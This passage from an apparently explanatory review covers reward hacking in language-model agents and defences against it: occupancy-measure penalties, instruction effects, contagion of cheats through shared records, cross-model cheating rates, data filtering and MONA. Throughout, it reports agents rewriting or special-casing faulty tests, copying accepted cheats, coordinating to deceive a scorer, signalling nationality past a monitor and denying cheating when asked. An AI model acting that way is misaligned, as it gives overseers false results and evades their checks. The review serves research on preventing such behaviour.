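*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a similar effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the base policy in each situation, with a slight preference for less insulin, and still push glucose far outside the healthy range.

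They therefore penalize changes in both the states a policy reaches and the actions it takes. The penalty uses the occupancy measure (the share of time spent on each action in each state), which coverage theory also uses.

Their guarantee requires the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions of the base policy. Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. Then

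$$P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where Z has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy π can raise the average of Z by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right side is positive, the true reward has improved. Unlike the guarantees for offline learning, this one allows the reward to be systematically wrong. A higher correlation calls for a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, over many steps, almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee.

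Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the practical algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. It lowers the reward for states and actions that the network classifies as much more typical of the new policy. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four simulations, with the best setting for each type of penalty.

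| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

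In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the self-driving cars learned to block motorway entrances so that traffic already on the road could move faster. Action penalties prevented this, but they gave almost no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic simulation and none in glucose control. Occupancy penalties achieved 86 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward gave in glucose control, but only 21 percent in the pandemic simulation.

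Choosing the best setting required the true reward, which designers would not have. But the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of settings, so a poor guess would do less damage. The two types of penalty are identical for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the difference matters only for systems that act over many steps.

An occupancy penalty also needs a description of the state that includes the unusual outcome. In the payment-system example, money goes missing only if all three fixes are test-only code. A network could detect this rare combination if its input covered the whole project, but not if it processed one fix at a time, because each fix is familiar on its own. The guarantee does not apply if the exploit is common enough to cancel the correlation, as it is for the coding assistant.

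### Contexts that make cheating normal

A KL penalty compares the new policy with the base policy in the same context. If something in that context makes the base policy likely to cheat, the penalty will hardly discourage cheating there.

Instructions alone can greatly change the probability that a model cheats. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to pass all the tests without modifying them, it cheated on 92 percent of the short problems with contradictory tests. When they told it to stop and report faulty tests, it cheated on 1 percent. A policy that always cheats would need a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from GPT-5 under the loose instructions and 4.6 nats under the strict ones. The strict instructions worked less well on OpenAI's o3 model, which still cheated on 33 percent.

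In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating shifted to a different kind of shortcut, so forbidding one exploit can make another more likely.

Other agents' work can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that an automatic check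 had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

The jump from 7 to 94 percent has two causes. Team agents also read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone raised cheating among single agents to 44 percent. In a later experiment that controlled the record's contents, showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent in the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

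For GPT-5.6 Luna, always cheating would require a divergence of 2.7 nats from the base distribution when it works alone, 0.8 once it has read the sentence about acceptance, and 0.04 once it has also seen an accepted cheat. An agent that can write to a shared record can therefore reduce the divergence that later cheating requires. Ten agents that always cheated would have a combined divergence of 8.2 nats if none saw another's work, but only 1.2 if each saw the previous agent's accepted cheat.

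Rejecting cheats only partly protected against copying. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because the "accepted" label acts as permission and because the record shows them a working method. The label clearly matters, since adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. But the method must matter too, because so many agents copied rejected cheats.

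The effect did not always last. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

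In most cases the experiments started with a planted cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found the first exploit itself, a weakness in a proof checker. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library where other agents looked for good techniques, and the group soon had false solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

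In another incident, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used a message board to discuss how to deceive an automatic scorer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those agents may have been unusually easy to influence, so the incident is weaker evidence of contagion than an experiment that controls what each agent sees.

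### Whether more capable models cheat more

Greater capability could make familiar exploits more common, because stronger models are better at finding flaws in tests and writing code to exploit them. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easier problems, which suggests that cheating takes some skill. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Sonnet 3.7.

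Models can cheat even when they understand the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models showed awareness that users did not want the behaviour, and disavowed cheating when asked. A more capable model could understand the user's wishes better and still cheat more.

Results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, suggest that training can outweigh any such effect of capability. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports average rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows how far a policy would have to move from some of these models to cheat every time, if each model cheated at its average rate on every task.

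| Model | Cheating rate | KL divergence if it always cheated (nats) | Increase in probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4.8 | 125 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 3.2 | 24 times |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.5 | 12.5 times |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.7 | 2 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.5 | 1.6 times |

Some of the strongest public models cheated least, the opposite of the general pattern in 2025. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The models also differ in their training, so these differences can't be attributed to capability alone. Many of the smaller differences are uncertain too. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

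Even at the lowest rate, a KL penalty leaves room for reward hacking. In Xu and colleagues' summarization experiment, an ordinary training run with a KL penalty ended 9.2 nats from its base policy, almost twice the divergence needed to make GPT-6.2 Astra cheat every time. A low average can also hide an exploit that the model already uses often in one scenario. A model that cheated 20 percent of the time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would average 0.8 percent, but always cheating in that one scenario would take only 1.6 nats.

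These tests measure cheating in finished models, so their results don't show how honest a model was before reinforcement learning or whether the exploits were already familiar to it. To find out, developers would have to run the same scenarios on the base policy and on later checkpoints, and record how often each kind of exploit appeared.

A low rate could also mean that some exploits went unnoticed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by building known exploits into the tasks, so that a program can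 tell when an agent uses one. This measures how readily agents use those exploits, but not how many others they could find.

### Filtering the data and correcting the labels

A familiar exploit is at least easy for developers to find. A sample of 100 answers from the coding assistant has a 99 percent chance of including test-only code, but only a 1 percent chance of including garbled text. Developers who recognize the exploit can remove it from the base policy's training data or give it a lower reward.

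Filtering makes the exploit rarer, so pessimism can work against it. Suppose the developers remove four-fifths of the test-only code and the base policy changes to match. The exploit's share falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, and the divergence of a policy that always uses the exploit rises from 3.0 to 4.6 nats. This is a modest gain under a KL limit, but filtering has a much larger effect on the correlation between proxy and true reward, which rises from −0.01 to 0.62.

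With this correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound applies. The penalty strength derived from it gives a policy that writes careful fixes 91 percent of the time, test-only code 8 percent and garbled text 0.6 percent. The policy's true reward is 0.82, above both the guaranteed minimum of 0.76 and the filtered base policy's 0.67. Pessimism therefore works much better here with filtering than alone.

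Developers can filter out only the cheating they can recognize. Zhong and colleagues used language models to identify cheating in transcripts. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of it on short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on repairs to large software projects. In one case, a monitor accepted a model's explanation that its cheat was necessary for compatibility with older software. The exploits that survive such a filter are likely to be the most convincing ones.

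Keeping even minor exploits in the data may be risky. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on fairly harmless examples led to reward hacking that required serious harm and evading oversight. Filtering the training data doesn't protect the model from exploits it reads later. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, yet one accepted cheat in the shared record changed their behaviour. It is therefore important to keep accepted exploits out of shared records as well as training data.

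Correcting labels changes the reward directly. The coding assistant's reward model predicts that raters will choose test-only code over an ordinary fix 60 percent of the time. If experts who always reject test-only code relabelled one in six of these comparisons, it would win only 50 percent of them, and the two responses would get the same score. Relabelling more would give the ordinary fix the higher score.

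Expert relabelling works when the experts can identify the mistake. It is harder with flattery or length, where experts may share the raters' preferences or disagree about how much is too much. Relabelling randomly chosen comparisons is also inefficient, because most may not involve the flaw. Developers would do better to look for pairs of answers that differ mainly in the suspected feature.

Changing the task can also reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but also lowered scores on solvable problems. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut cheating on repairs with contradictory tests from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

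For teams of agents, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but their timing mattered. When the team chat contained a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, and 82 percent cheated if the record marked it as accepted.

### Limiting multi-step optimization

Farquhar and colleagues instead propose MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which does not require a record of familiar behaviour. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high total reward but not enough alone. MONA prevents later rewards from reinforcing the earlier steps that made them possible.

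In place of the rewards expected later, MONA adds an approval reward:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r_{\text{immediate}}(s,a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s,a),$$

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but mainly in ways that make sense to the overseer.

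In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for valid tests, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1.0, and the code that follows earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.7 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the decision to write easy tests with a total of 2.0, compared with 1.7 for thorough tests. MONA credits both decisions with 1.0, so it gives the model no incentive to write easy tests.

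The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests, and it scored well on these but poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA version had a lower training reward but did better on the held-back tests, even though both versions received the same feedback at each step.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject each loan. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor that penalized any discussion of nationality, even implicit, did not catch this. With MONA, the model did not learn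 to do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing nationality.

A slightly negative summary of a loan application is not unusual, so a detector of strange answers might have missed the exploit. MONA prevented it by removing the incentive to coordinate the two steps. When the researchers instead based approval on a separate, frozen model's decisions, the signalling returned because the agent could again get more reward by influencing the outcome.

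MONA can't prevent exploits that need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that their programming agent could still write code that returned the expected test answers, and that MONA does not solve sycophancy. They don't recommend it for current systems because it also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Developers would have to divide the work into steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately. Even then, the agent has an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is.
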